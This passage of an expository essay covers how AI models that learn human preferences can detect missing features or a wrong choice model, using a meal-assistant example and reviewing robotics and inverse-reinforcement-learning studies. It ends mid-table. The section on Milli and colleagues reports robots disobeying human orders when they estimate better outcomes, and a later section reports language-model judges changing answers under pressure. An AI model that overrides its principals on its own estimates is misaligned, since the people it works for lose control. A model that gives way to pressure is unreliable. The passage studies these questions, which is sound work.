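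The meal assistant shows how much this can matter. Suppose it adds three salt hypotheses instead of one, each combining a dislike of salt with one of the old weightings of price and time, and divides the same 1 percentage point equally among them. Before it knew about salt, the odds that its user cares about price and not time, rather than about both equally, were 75 to 1. The odds are now about 3 to 1, counting the versions with and without salt together. The assistant had based its confidence on her rejection of six quick meals, but a dislike of salt explains those rejections even if price played no part.

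Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule still holds here, because the old hypotheses left salt out and so gave it no weight. The odds between those exact hypotheses are still 75 to 1. But the answer to the broader question of how she weighs price against time has changed, and an agent that preserved the old odds on that question would keep its conclusion despite having lost most of the reason for it.

Defenders of the rule can reply that in such cases the person first becomes aware of something, which leaves the old ratios unchanged, and then learns from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson call the second step artificial, since nothing new has happened to prompt it. Their objection is convincing for the jealous partner but less so for a machine with a log, which can add a column for salt and then go back over the ten meals.

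### Expecting a discovery without knowing what it is

The rule for growing awareness applies after a discovery. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) models someone who expects to make one. It adds an abstract outcome x, which stands for "none of the above", to the list of known outcomes. If each of two medicines may succeed, fail or have some effect that nobody has imagined, there are nine possible states of the world, and only four can be fully described in advance. The probability a patient gives to the other five measures how strongly she expects a surprise.

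Good evidence can support such an expectation. If a company found that 300 of its last 1,000 users cared about something its meal assistant did not measure, it could reasonably assign the catch-all hypothesis a probability of 30 per cent for the next user. It might also use the same records to replace the arbitrary 0.5 with the rejection rate among those 300 users. But the records would cover only the omissions that somebody eventually found, and the assistant could not use them to determine which of tonight's dishes to avoid.

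Karni and Vierø also allow a discovery to increase a person's sense of ignorance. Mapping an unknown region left less of the Earth to explore, whereas discovering atoms or the structure of DNA opened up new questions. In open-minded Bayesianism, by contrast, each new hypothesis uses up some of the catch-all's prior. That seems wrong for the meal assistant. When it learns about salt, it also learns that its designers recorded no ingredients, which is a reason to expect trouble with chilli and peanuts too.

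### No score for an unstated value function

So far the catch-all has only had to predict what people do. An agent that acts on its value model also has to know how good each action is. If the stated hypotheses are h and the catch-all has probability τ, the expected value of an action a is

Σ P(h) × value of a under h + τ × value of a under the catch-all

and the last term has no definite value. Suppose every stated hypothesis values a certain dish at 1.1, and the catch-all has 5 per cent. If the dish would be worth −10 to the user under her real, unstated preferences, ordering it has an expected value of 0.55. If it would be worth −30, the expected value is −0.46. The assistant should order in the first case and not in the second, and it has no way to tell which it is in.

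Salmon's ratios are no use here, because the value of an action is a sum over all the hypotheses. Keeping a set of values is also harder than keeping a set of probabilities. A probability always lies between 0 and 1, but an unstated value function might regard a dish as a disaster. A designer can impose a limit, such as −10, but that amounts to an assumption about how bad the things nobody thought of can be. (How cautious an agent should be when it cannot rule out a disaster is a question in its own right.)

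Karni and Vierø give the unknown outcome x its own utility, which they infer from a person's choices. This utility is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone who finds it exciting. The approach works for the two medicines because a patient can believe that a new drug is more likely than an old one to have an unimagined effect, and choose accordingly.

With an unstated value function, there is no such difference. If the meal assistant is wrong about what its user values, it is wrong whichever dish it serves. Suppose it gives every dish a value of −10 under the catch-all. The last term is then −0.5 for both a salty soup and an unsalted stew. That may lead the assistant to ask before ordering, but it cannot make it prefer the stew. For that, the assistant would need to know that her unstated preferences favour the stew, which is itself a hypothesis it could add to the list.

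## Detection tested on human orders and physical corrections

An agent that suspects a gap in its hypotheses, but cannot identify what is missing, can still follow orders. It then has to decide when to act on its own estimate of human preferences instead. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built two tests to help with this decision. They tried one on simulated orders and the other on people who demonstrated a task to a robot arm or pushed the arm while it worked.

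### Obedience and missing features

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a repeated game. In each round, a human who knows her own preferences orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot takes either that action or another. She follows the noisy-choice formula, so she sometimes orders something that isn't best for her. The robot learns her weights from her orders. Two quantities describe how it behaves:

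- obedience, the probability that the robot follows the order
- autonomy advantage, the average extra reward from what the robot does, compared with what she ordered

A blindly obedient robot has an autonomy advantage of zero. If the robot's model is right, its best policy is to average the possible weights over its posterior and take the action that scores highest under that average. Milli and colleagues prove that this policy never does worse on average than blind obedience, and that the two coincide only if the human never makes a mistake. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human, so disobedience alone doesn't show that its model is wrong.

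The simulations use ten actions and ten features, with both the weights and the feature values drawn from a normal distribution. They also use β = 2, but the formula divides by β where the usual one multiplies, so a higher β means a more random human, and a β of 2 corresponds to a rationality coefficient of 0.5.

When the robot's model had unnecessary features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but it still reached the full autonomy advantage in the end. When the model lacked features, the robot obeyed less than it should have. Its autonomy advantage could then become negative, meaning its owner would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

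### Orders that no preferences could justify

An order is undominated if at least one set of weights makes it the best available action. In an example from the same paper, three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. No set of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others, so a robot that acts on estimated weights will never choose it. A human who orders it either has made a mistake or cares about something other than the two features.

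Suppose the meal assistant's user can order either a salty soup, which scores 1.1 for both price and speed, or an unsalted stew, which scores 0.8 for both. She orders the stew. The soup is worth more under all three of the assistant's hypotheses, so her order is dominated.

Extra features make a robot more obedient because more of the actions a human might order can then be best under some weighting of the features. With ten actions and one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest scores on that feature can be best. With two normally distributed features, between five and six of the ten can be best on average. With nine or more features, all ten can be best.

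Milli and colleagues turn this into a test for missing features:

1. The robot follows every order for the first ten rounds.
2. For each of those orders, it ignores the other nine and finds the weights that make that single order most probable.
3. It checks whether a robot with those weights would have taken the ordered action.
4. If the share of orders that pass is too far below 1, the robot stays obedient from then on. Otherwise it starts to act on an estimate from all the orders.

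In the simulations, a robot with missing features earned more reward with the test than without it, and a robot with a complete set of features did equally well either way.

The test depends on maximum-likelihood estimation, which chooses the weights that give the data the highest probability and ignores the prior. If an order is undominated, some weights make it the best action, and scaling those weights up moves its probability towards 1. Milli and colleagues cap the size of the weights, because otherwise no maximum exists. A robot using the fitted weights therefore follows every undominated order, so a refusal shows that the order was dominated. A wrong β doesn't affect the test, because it only rescales the fitted weights and leaves the choice of action unchanged.

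This test doesn't work for a robot that averages over its posterior, because its prior can lead it to refuse a reasonable first order. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear what simple property could replace it. The meal assistant has the same difficulty once it is 98.7 per cent sure that its user cares only about price. If she orders an expensive quick dish, it will disagree with her, but her order is not dominated, since a preference for quick meals would explain it.

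The test can also fail to detect that a feature is missing. In the simulated setting, a robot that knew nine of the ten features could justify every order, so it would get a perfect score however much the tenth feature mattered. Because the test checks each order separately, it cannot detect orders that make sense one at a time but not together. It would also miss the dislike of salt if the salty dishes were quick and expensive and the unsalted ones slow and cheap. Every order for an unsalted dish would look like thrift, and after ten rounds the assistant would start overruling its user.

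False alarms are possible too. With ten actions and two features, a person who orders at random gives a dominated order about 45 per cent of the time, so the robot would go on obeying her even if its features were complete. The test therefore needs dominated orders to be rare when the model is right. (The paper says "undominated" at this point, which must be a slip.)

### Estimating β along with the preferences

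An earlier example showed that an agent can hide a bad fit from some checks by lowering β. Bobu and colleagues use the lowered β itself as the alarm. Their robot doesn't assume a value for β. It keeps a joint probability for every combination of a hypothesis h and a value of β, and updates them together:

P(h, β | input) ∝ P(h, β) × P(input | h, β)

The robot then finds the most probable β for each hypothesis. If it is below a threshold for every hypothesis, the robot flags its hypotheses as inadequate, because even the best one makes the person look nearly random. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. A low β also limits the damage from input the robot cannot explain, since the robot learns little from someone who seems to choose at random.

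Since doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β, the robot can compare β between hypotheses only if their weights have the same overall size. Bobu and colleagues therefore scale every set of weights so that their squares sum to 1. The meal assistant's weights sum to 1, which also fixes their scale. The table shows the β that best fits each version of the assistant's ten meals. The last hypothesis is not in the assistant's hypothesis space.

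| Hypothesis | Equally cheap and quick meals | Salty meals quick |
|---|---|---|
| Only price matters | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both matter equally | 0 | 0 |
| Only time matters | 0 | 0 |
| Both matter equally, and she dislikes salt | No upper limit | No upper limit |

In the first version, the best β is zero for all three of the assistant's hypotheses, so it raises the flag. In the second, "only price matters" explains the choices moderately well, so whether the assistant raises the flag depends on the threshold, which has no natural value. Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating it on a few simulated examples, only some of which the robot's features can explain.

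### Pedestrians and unknown goals

This reading of β came from work on predicting where people will walk. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) consider a small drone that must cross a room without hitting someone. The drone assumes the person is heading for a known goal by the most direct route. β measures how well this assumption currently describes the person, not how rational they are. When the person strays from the expected route, the drone's estimate of β falls, its predictions spread out, and it gives them more room. Between observations, its beliefs about β drift back towards uniform, so recent steps count for more than old ones.

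They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared a drone that inferred β with two that kept it fixed, at 0.05 and 10.

| Situation | Result of inferring β |
|---|---|
| The walker goes straight to a known goal | About as safe and efficient as a fixed β |
| She steps around a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about | Greater distance from her, and a faster flight |
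| She visits two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar distance from her, but a flight several seconds faster |

The drone can do all this without identifying why its predictions failed. It should keep its distance whether the walker is avoiding coffee or wandering absent-mindedly. A robot that learns preferences has a harder task, because it has to decide whether a person's behaviour should change its estimate of what they want.

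*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to a robot arm that a person steers with a keyboard. The robot guesses the person's goal from a list and helps by mixing its own movements with theirs. In one simulated test, the arm moved along the best path to a goal that was missing from the list. The probability the robot assigned to one of the two listed goals quickly rose to 1, because the path fitted that goal better than the other. A robot that gave help in proportion to this probability would have taken over completely and moved towards the wrong goal.

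The estimated β stayed low for both known goals. Zurek and colleagues set the person's share of control to 1/β, or to 1 if β is below 1, so she kept full control. Based on her movements, the robot assigned one of the two goals a probability near 1, but the low β showed that neither goal explained those movements well.

### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

Bobu and colleagues tested their method on demonstrations by 12 people, who guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were movement efficiency and the arm's distance from the table and from the laptop. Its hypothesis space contained 19 combinations of weights on these features, each paired with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The robot worked out how likely a demonstration was by comparing it with 1,500 other paths the arm could have taken.

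The researchers told the participants what to aim for, so they knew in each case whether the robot had the relevant feature.

| Participants' aim | Did the robot have the feature? | Inference from single demonstrations | Inference from all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Right weights and high β for 10 of the 12 | Right weights, β of about 1 |
| Avoid the person's body | No | Low β for every hypothesis | β lower still |
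| Avoid the person's body, from a different starting position | No | Low β for some, but high confidence in "avoid the laptop" for others | Low β, with the laptop slightly favoured |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner | Right weights, fairly high β |

The method works as intended in the first two rows. In the first row, β was only about 1 for the whole group, although a single good demonstration could raise it to 100, because the other two participants brought the cup too close to the laptop. A threshold that suits single demonstrations may therefore be wrong for pooled demonstrations.

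The last row shows that people can look noisy even when the robot has the right feature. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best path by its measure dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Most participants lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them. The robot's measure was based on height, which the participants also cared about, but it ranked paths differently than they did. The robot still found the right weights once it had all 12 demonstrations.

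### How efficiently a person pushes

A robot that is pushed during a task has little time to weigh every combination of preferences and β. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), the first version of this work, therefore introduced a faster estimate. It assumes that a person decides how she wants the robot's features to change, then makes that change with as little effort as possible. If a much weaker push would have changed the known features by the same amount, she was probably trying to change something else.

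The 2020 version of the formula is

β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the person's push and ‖u‖² is its effort, the sum of the squares of its components. The weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount is u*. The number of components is k, and λ sets how much the model assumes that effort matters to her.

Suppose the robot's only feature is height, a push has two components, and λ is 1. A person pushes down with a force of 1 and sideways with a force of 0.3. Her effort is 1.09, and pushing straight down would have taken an effort of 1, so β is 2/(2 × 0.09), or about 11. If she pushes sideways with a force of 3 instead, her effort is 10, and β falls to 0.11. With that push, she may have wanted to move the robot away from her body and lowered it by accident.

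The robot then converts β into a probability that its features explain the push, and scales its learning to match. In a simplified form, the rule is

new weights = old weights − α × P(explained) × change in features

where α sets the speed of learning and the weights measure costs. If P(explained) is 1, the robot learns from the push in full, as earlier methods always did. If it is 0, the weights stay the same. (Whether a robot should simply ignore such a push is a separate question.)

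To find out which values of β to expect, the researchers ran a corrections study with 12 people who had not given demonstrations. Each participant pushed the arm once per run to change its distance from the table, its distance from the participant, or the angle of the cup. The robot followed a fixed path and did not learn from the pushes. Afterwards, the researchers calculated β as if the robot had known about different subsets of the features, so the same push could count as explained under one subset but not another.

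On average, β was significantly higher for explained pushes than for unexplained ones (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). But this F value means that the difference between the two kinds of push accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in β, once differences between people are set aside. Unexplained pushes mostly gave values near zero, but explained ones ranged widely because some people push more efficiently than others, so a single low value is weak evidence of a missing feature.

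The study also found that even unexplained pushes noticeably changed the robot's known features, so a robot that learned from every push would have changed weights that the person did not want to change.

### Less wrong learning, but no right learning

The next experiment tested whether estimating β helps a robot that learns during the task. Twelve participants corrected the arm in four tasks, each with two versions of the robot. One version assumed that its features explained every push, and the other estimated β. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Participants saw the desired path before they began, so they were all trying to teach the same thing.

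The researchers measured regret, the difference in features between the robot's path and the desired path. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β reduced regret significantly (p = 0.001) and made the robot's weights change less. When the robot had the feature, the two versions did not differ detectably (p = 0.9991), so the extra caution did no obvious harm.

In a survey, participants reported that the robot that estimated β learned fewer things they didn't intend and that they had to undo fewer corrections (p = 0.0046). Both papers report seven degrees of freedom, so the p-value should be closer to 0.02, but the conclusion would be the same. The survey found no significant difference in whether the robot did the task as participants wanted (p = 0.35) or seemed to understand what they wanted (p = 0.46). It had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest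 improvement.

Suppose a person tries to straighten the cup, and the robot has no feature for the cup's angle. A robot that always learns may decide that the person wants the cup closer to the table. The more cautious robot has lower regret because it leaves its preference about height unchanged, but it also learns nothing about the angle and will tilt the cup again on the next run. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in both papers, and the first says that a robot should ideally also identify the missing feature and add it to its model.

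Similarly, the meal assistant would stop concluding from rejected salty meals that its user dislikes quick food. This would keep the false conclusion from making its other recommendations worse, but the assistant would still serve her salty soup.

### When avoiding a body looks like avoiding a laptop

In the third row of the table of demonstrations, the participants were trying to keep the coffee away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that. Some demonstrations still gave it high confidence, because from the new starting position some participants took a route that also stayed well clear of the laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop, so it concluded that they cared about the laptop.

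No threshold on β can detect this mistake, because the false explanation fits the data. The robot would do well as long as the laptop stayed where it was, but might bring the cup close to someone if the laptop moved. Similarly, a preference for cheap food explains the meal assistant's record only while the cheap meals happen to be the unsalted ones.

Other participants took a more direct route that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop. Their demonstrations gave a low β for every hypothesis. The 12 demonstrations together also gave a low β for every hypothesis, although the laptop hypothesis did slightly better than the rest. The robot avoided a confident mistake about the group because some people happened to take a route that separated the two features. If all 12 had taken the first route, additional demonstrations would only have made the robot more confident in the laptop hypothesis.

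### Richer hypotheses and more varied input

A richer hypothesis space makes such false explanations more common. If the meal assistant could also use negative weights, the hypothesis that its user dislikes cheap quick food would raise the best β for the original ten meals from 0 to about 0.4. Irrelevant features are a bigger problem. With twenty irrelevant attributes in its records, the assistant had a 9 per cent chance of finding one that matched the six rejections exactly, and with 200 the chance rises to about 61 per cent. If it found one, the hypothesis that she dislikes that attribute would fit perfectly, β would be as high as the assistant allowed, and the assistant would raise no flag.

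This problem is severe for neural networks that learn a reward directly from raw data. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who steers a cup around a laptop. From one demonstration, a flexible learner could equally well conclude that she wants to keep the cup upright or that she likes curved paths.

Milli and colleagues recommend extra features because they make a robot more obedient, but extra features also make it harder for the robot to notice that one is still missing. Their own test shows this conflict, since a robot with enough features can justify any order.

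Bobu and colleagues see no solution except more input, and more varied input. More input of the same kind makes chance matches unlikely. If the assistant served ten more meals with the same pattern of rejections, the probability that any of the 200 irrelevant attributes matched both sets would be below half of one per cent. But if salt and speed were linked in both sets, separating them would take more varied meals.

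Varied input can break that link. Suppose the salty meals in the first ten were quick and expensive, but in the next ten the six salty meals are cheap and slow and the four unsalted ones are quick and expensive. The user again rejects every salty meal and accepts the rest. The best β for "only price matters" falls from 1.5 to 0 over the twenty meals and stays at 0 for the other two hypotheses, so the assistant raises the flag. This works even if nobody knows about salt, and a designer could get similar variety by choosing dishes at random.

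A robot can also ask for the input it lacks. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature its own β, a measure of how carefully the person attended to that feature during a demonstration. A low β for one feature means that the demonstrations give little information about it, not that the person is careless in general. In a study with 12 participants, the robot either named the feature it was unsure about, showed what it had learned, or only asked for more demonstrations. The quality of the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature and fell by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two conditions.

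The gain also depended on how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. Once the robot had named a feature, it could assume that people were attending to that feature, and so give the new demonstrations more weight on it and less on the others. Without this weighting, the reward got worse even when the robot had named the feature. The robot also already had every feature in the study, and it always named the right one. The meal assistant cannot ask about salt this way because it has no salt feature to name.

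Sometimes no movement of the robot can distinguish between two explanations for a person's correction. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a robot that should avoid a laptop with a cup right beside it. Whenever someone moves the arm away from the laptop, it also moves away from the cup. Ngui and colleagues therefore keep the arm's path fixed and let the person move the objects. If the person moves only the laptop, only the laptop can explain the change.

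The researchers compared four learning models. When they moved the arm, all four learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop, one model learned roughly the right preference, and two others learned to avoid too wide an area. The fourth, an older method, could not connect the preference with the laptop because its input held too little information about the scene. The researchers produced all the examples themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop.

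## Telling a wrong value model from a mistaken correction

If a robot's best estimate of β is low under every hypothesis, the person may be choosing carelessly, or the robot may have no hypothesis that describes what she wants. Either can make her input look random. For example, if the meal assistant sets β to 0, its user's six rejections in ten become unremarkable (a probability of 0.38), and it attributes to carelessness choices that a dislike of salt would explain. This is an identification problem, meaning that different explanations predict the same data, so more data of the same kind cannot solve it. The agent needs either data that the explanations predict differently or an assumption about the person.

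### Any preference fits some way of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone does not determine a person's reward function. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes every bias and lapse. An agent that sees only the behaviour has to infer both. Any reward function is consistent with that behaviour when paired with some planner, because a planner can produce the same behaviour regardless of the reward.

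One might hope that a preference for simple explanations would help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Applied to the meal assistant's user, these would be:

- She wants nothing, and accepts or rejects meals regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
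- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always fails.

Each false explanation needs a program that predicts the user's behaviour, plus a few extra lines. The true explanation must also predict her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that it is longer, because it must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to a program's length, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a user who dislikes salt and chooses well from one who loves salt and chooses badly.

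Further observation doesn't help, because the theorem holds even when the agent knows what the person would do in every situation. That includes what she would say if asked, since answering is also behaviour. But an agent that may make assumptions can still learn from her answers. If the assistant assumes that people usually answer simple questions truthfully, her answer about salt becomes evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some of them because they often agree about who is being irrational. The noisy-choice formula is also a normative assumption, and an agent that lets β fall to 0 abandons it.

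Their poker example suggests another solution. Alice has a hand that is very likely to win, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he will. Someone who could see how she reached her decision could tell which explanation is right, but only if they already knew what each step of her thinking meant.

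### How wrong the choice model can be

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask a narrower question: when does a learner that assumes a specific but incorrect rule for how people choose still learn the right reward? They give the learner unlimited data and judge the learned reward by how it ranks policies, which specify what to do in every situation.

| Error in the assumed choice model | What the learner still gets right |
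|---|---|
| Noisy choice with the wrong β | The ranking of all policies |
| Noisy choice, when the person follows another rule but takes the best action most often | The best policies, but not always the ranking of the others |
| Perfect choice, when the person makes any mistakes | Nothing guaranteed |
| The wrong discount rate, or a wrong model of how actions change the world | Nothing guaranteed |

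So if salt is one of the meal assistant's features, a wrong positive value of β may cause the assistant to misjudge how strongly its user dislikes salt, but not whether she does. A harder case is a user who wrongly believes that salty meals contain something she is allergic to. If she would enjoy those meals and they would do her no harm, rejecting them is the worse action, yet she rejects them nearly every time, so her mistake is outside the range that the noisy-choice formula allows.

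Errors don't have to be large to do damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in predicting behaviour can lead a learner to a reward that ranks policies in nearly the opposite order. Very mild preferences show how. With β = 2, a user who values salty meals 0.01 more than unsalted ones chooses them 50.5 per cent of the time, and a user with the opposite preference chooses them 49.5 per cent of the time. An error of one percentage point is enough to confuse the two. (In this example neither user would lose much, since neither cares much.)

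The result for discount rates is more worrying. A reward function can include a bonus for entering a situation and a penalty for leaving it, set so that they cancel over time at one discount rate. At that rate they have no effect on behaviour, however large they are. At a slightly different rate they no longer quite cancel, and if they are large enough, the remainder can outweigh everything the person cares about. The meal assistant avoids this problem only because it scores one dinner at a time.

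These are worst cases, and Hong and Bhatia report experiments with several biases in which the learned reward improved steadily as the human model did. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and Bhatia's theoretical guarantees rely on a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold in typical problems. Neither side's results rule out that an agent with a fairly accurate model of human choice could infer rewards well. But the guarantees in the table assume that the true reward is among those the learner considers. Restricting the set of possible rewards can remove some of the worst cases, but Skalse and Abate warn that designers who do this must make sure the set still includes the true reward. An assistant without a salt feature leaves the true reward out, so even a perfect model of its user's mistakes would not be enough.

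### Where the mistakes fall

The pattern of the user's rejections is evidence against the assistant's hypotheses, whatever the value of β. There are 210 ways to choose six meals from ten, so if the six rejections fell at random, the chance that they would fall on exactly the six salty meals would be 1 in 210. This chance is the same for every value of β, because each of the assistant's hypotheses values the ten meals equally and so gives each meal the same chance of rejection.

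The evidence is fragile with so few meals. Suppose she had accidentally accepted one salty meal and rejected one unsalted meal. The chance of a match at least that close would be 25 in 210, or 12 per cent. If she made the same two slips over twenty meals, twelve of them salty, the chance would be about 1 in 1,300.

The test assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to salt, and that the assistant did not choose salt from a long list of attributes because it happened to match. If the assistant tends to serve salty ready meals when she gets home late, and she rejects almost anything when she is tired, her tiredness will look like a dislike of salt.

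A pattern in people's choices can also come from something other than a preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason. If a meal assistant showed four dishes in a row and always put the saltiest on the left, it could mistake this effect for a dislike of salt. Shuffling the dishes would expose this error but not the mistaken allergy, whose effect depends on the salt rather than the dish's position.

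### Choices after reflection

People who make a careless mistake will often correct it when they look again. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, using choices between lotteries. Participants first said which rules they wanted their choices to follow, such as that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. The researchers used a selected rule to make some choices for the participant, with real money at stake. Participants then chose between lotteries, saw where their choices had broken their own rules, and could change the choice, the rule, both or neither.

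About 85 per cent of participants wanted the rules, while about 10 per cent wanted reversed versions of them, so they weren't simply agreeing with whatever the researchers proposed. When a choice conflicted with a rule, participants changed the choice in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 per cent, so reflection identified many mistaken choices and some mistaken statements of principle. In just over a third of cases they left the conflict in place, and reflection didn't show which was mistaken.

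*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) also found that some people came to see their choices as mistakes, in bets with unknown odds. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) found that people broke most of the rules steadily less often as they repeated their choices. A meal assistant could likewise show its user the six dishes she rejected and ask her to choose again.

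The method assumes that a second look brings the user closer to what she really wants, which can fail if the assistant persuades her. An assistant that explains at length why she ought to like the soup is no longer measuring her preferences. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the existing tests all involve some "education" or "preaching". Armstrong and Mindermann cite an older experiment in which researchers argued for one answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some participants then reversed their view of what was rational.

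Reflection alone also won't correct a false belief, since she will go on avoiding the dishes for as long as she thinks they could make her ill, but facts can. Suppose the assistant shows her a reliable list of ingredients with no trace of the allergen and offers the six meals again. If she dislikes salt, she should still reject each meal nine times in ten. If only the false belief put her off, she should now accept each one nine times in ten. Accepting five of the six would favour the false belief over the dislike of salt by 6,561 to 1. This assumes that she trusts the list and that the list is right. She may know about an allergy that the assistant has never heard of, in which case the false belief is the assistant's.

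### Agreement between people

Independent people are unlikely to make the same careless mistake. After the ten misleading meals, the assistant was so sure its user would like a cheap soup that, even after she refused it, the odds were still about 10 to 1 that she would like it. With β = 2, each independent refusal divides the odds by about 7.4. If two friends who know her tastes as well as she does also refuse the soup on her behalf, the odds become about 5 to 1 that she would not like it.

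This works only if their errors are independent. If all three people read the same mistaken warning about the soup, the second and third refusals add no evidence, and the odds should stay at 10 to 1. Agreement therefore rules out a random slip but not a shared bias.

Collecting more opinions does not correct errors that have a common cause. Wu reversed 30 per cent of the labels in a set of human comparisons, then trained a reward model on them. When Wu reversed the labels on the clearest comparisons, 23 per cent of the model's preferences flipped. When Wu reversed those on the closest comparisons, where people are also most easily misled, 40 per cent flipped, nearly as many as when Wu reversed half of all the labels at random.

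Disagreement between people is even harder to interpret. If everyone else likes the soup, the user may still dislike it, and an assistant that treated her as mistaken would be cooking for other people's tastes instead of hers. Agreement is better evidence about facts, such as whether a pan is on fire, than about tastes.

### Tasks with known answers

An agent can estimate how reliable someone is by watching her do tasks where it already knows what she wants. For example, the assistant might offer its user the same dish at two prices, twenty times over several weeks. If she picks the more expensive one only once, random choice is a poor explanation, because it would lead to one or fewer expensive picks in only about 1 of every 50,000 sets of twenty choices.

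Economists use the same idea to infer beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone are not enough to identify a person's rewards, beliefs and discount rate all at once. But if researchers can assume that a tennis player wants to win the game, they can use her serves to study what she believes about her chances.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested a general version in simulation. Their demonstrators moved around small grids with rewards in seven squares. Some were short-sighted, some were too confident or too cautious about slipping, and some gave in to nearby temptations. One learner used 7,000 examples with known rewards to train a neural network to imitate how the demonstrator planned, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000 examples. The table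 shows the average share of the possible reward that an agent earned by acting on each learner's inferences.

| How the learner treats mistakes | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes there are none | 67% |
| Assumes ordinary noise | 80% |
| Learns them from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learns them together with the rewards, starting from a model of good planning | 86% |
| Learns them together with the rewards, with no such start | 3% |

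Known rewards clearly helped here. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) contrast this two-step method with learning everything from a single stream of behaviour, the case Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers. But when the demonstrator made no mistakes, the learner with the flexible network and known rewards earned 87 per cent, while one with an exact model of good planning earned 98 per cent.

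The method assumes that people make the same mistakes in different tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. Evidence from shoppers supports their caution. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, studied 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They measured how closely a single utility function could fit each customer's purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months, and did the same for 22 choices about dividing tokens between two risky accounts. The two scores were uncorrelated. In a second experiment, scores on three laboratory tasks, one of them about food, were moderately correlated.

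Household shopping may be a noisier measure than a laboratory task. Even so, an assistant could not safely conclude from a user's careful quiz answers that she chooses dinner carefully, and a perfect score on prices would not reveal a false belief about salt.

### Asking for reasons

The most obvious test is to ask the user why she rejected the meals. If she says they were too salty, the assistant has learned something it could not have learned by counting rejections by price and time. If she says she is allergic to an ingredient, it can check that claim. Both conclusions assume that people know their reasons and report them accurately.

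People can fail to notice when their own choices are misreported to them. In Wu's main experiment, fifty participants read pairs of AI-written answers and picked the better one. On four trials each, they then saw the answer they had rejected, presented as their choice, and had to justify choosing it. They missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant rejected an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, which contained factual errors, then praised it as specific and accurate when it was presented as their choice.

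These were quick judgements of unfamiliar text, and people probably know more about their own dinners. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they hadn't reported a swap. But the experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the stated reason caused the choice. Replacing people with language models doesn't solve the problem. Wu tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 as judges, and the typical model changed its answer about 91 per cent of the time when explicitly pressured to do so.

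The form of a question matters too. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) reviews experiments in which people appear more cautious about risk when they choose between two gambles than when they put a price on each. General principles are no safer as a guide. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, participants who wanted to follow a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. An agent can compare answers to several forms of a question, but it still has to decide which form to trust. (How it should choose its questions is a separate matter.)

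### What the rival explanations predict

No single test separates all the explanations, but they predict different results across several tests. The table applies these tests to the user who rejected the salty meals.

| Explanation | Where rejections fall | After she reconsiders | Other people | Tasks with known answers | Her stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Anywhere | Many change | No shared pattern | Frequent errors | Vague or changing |
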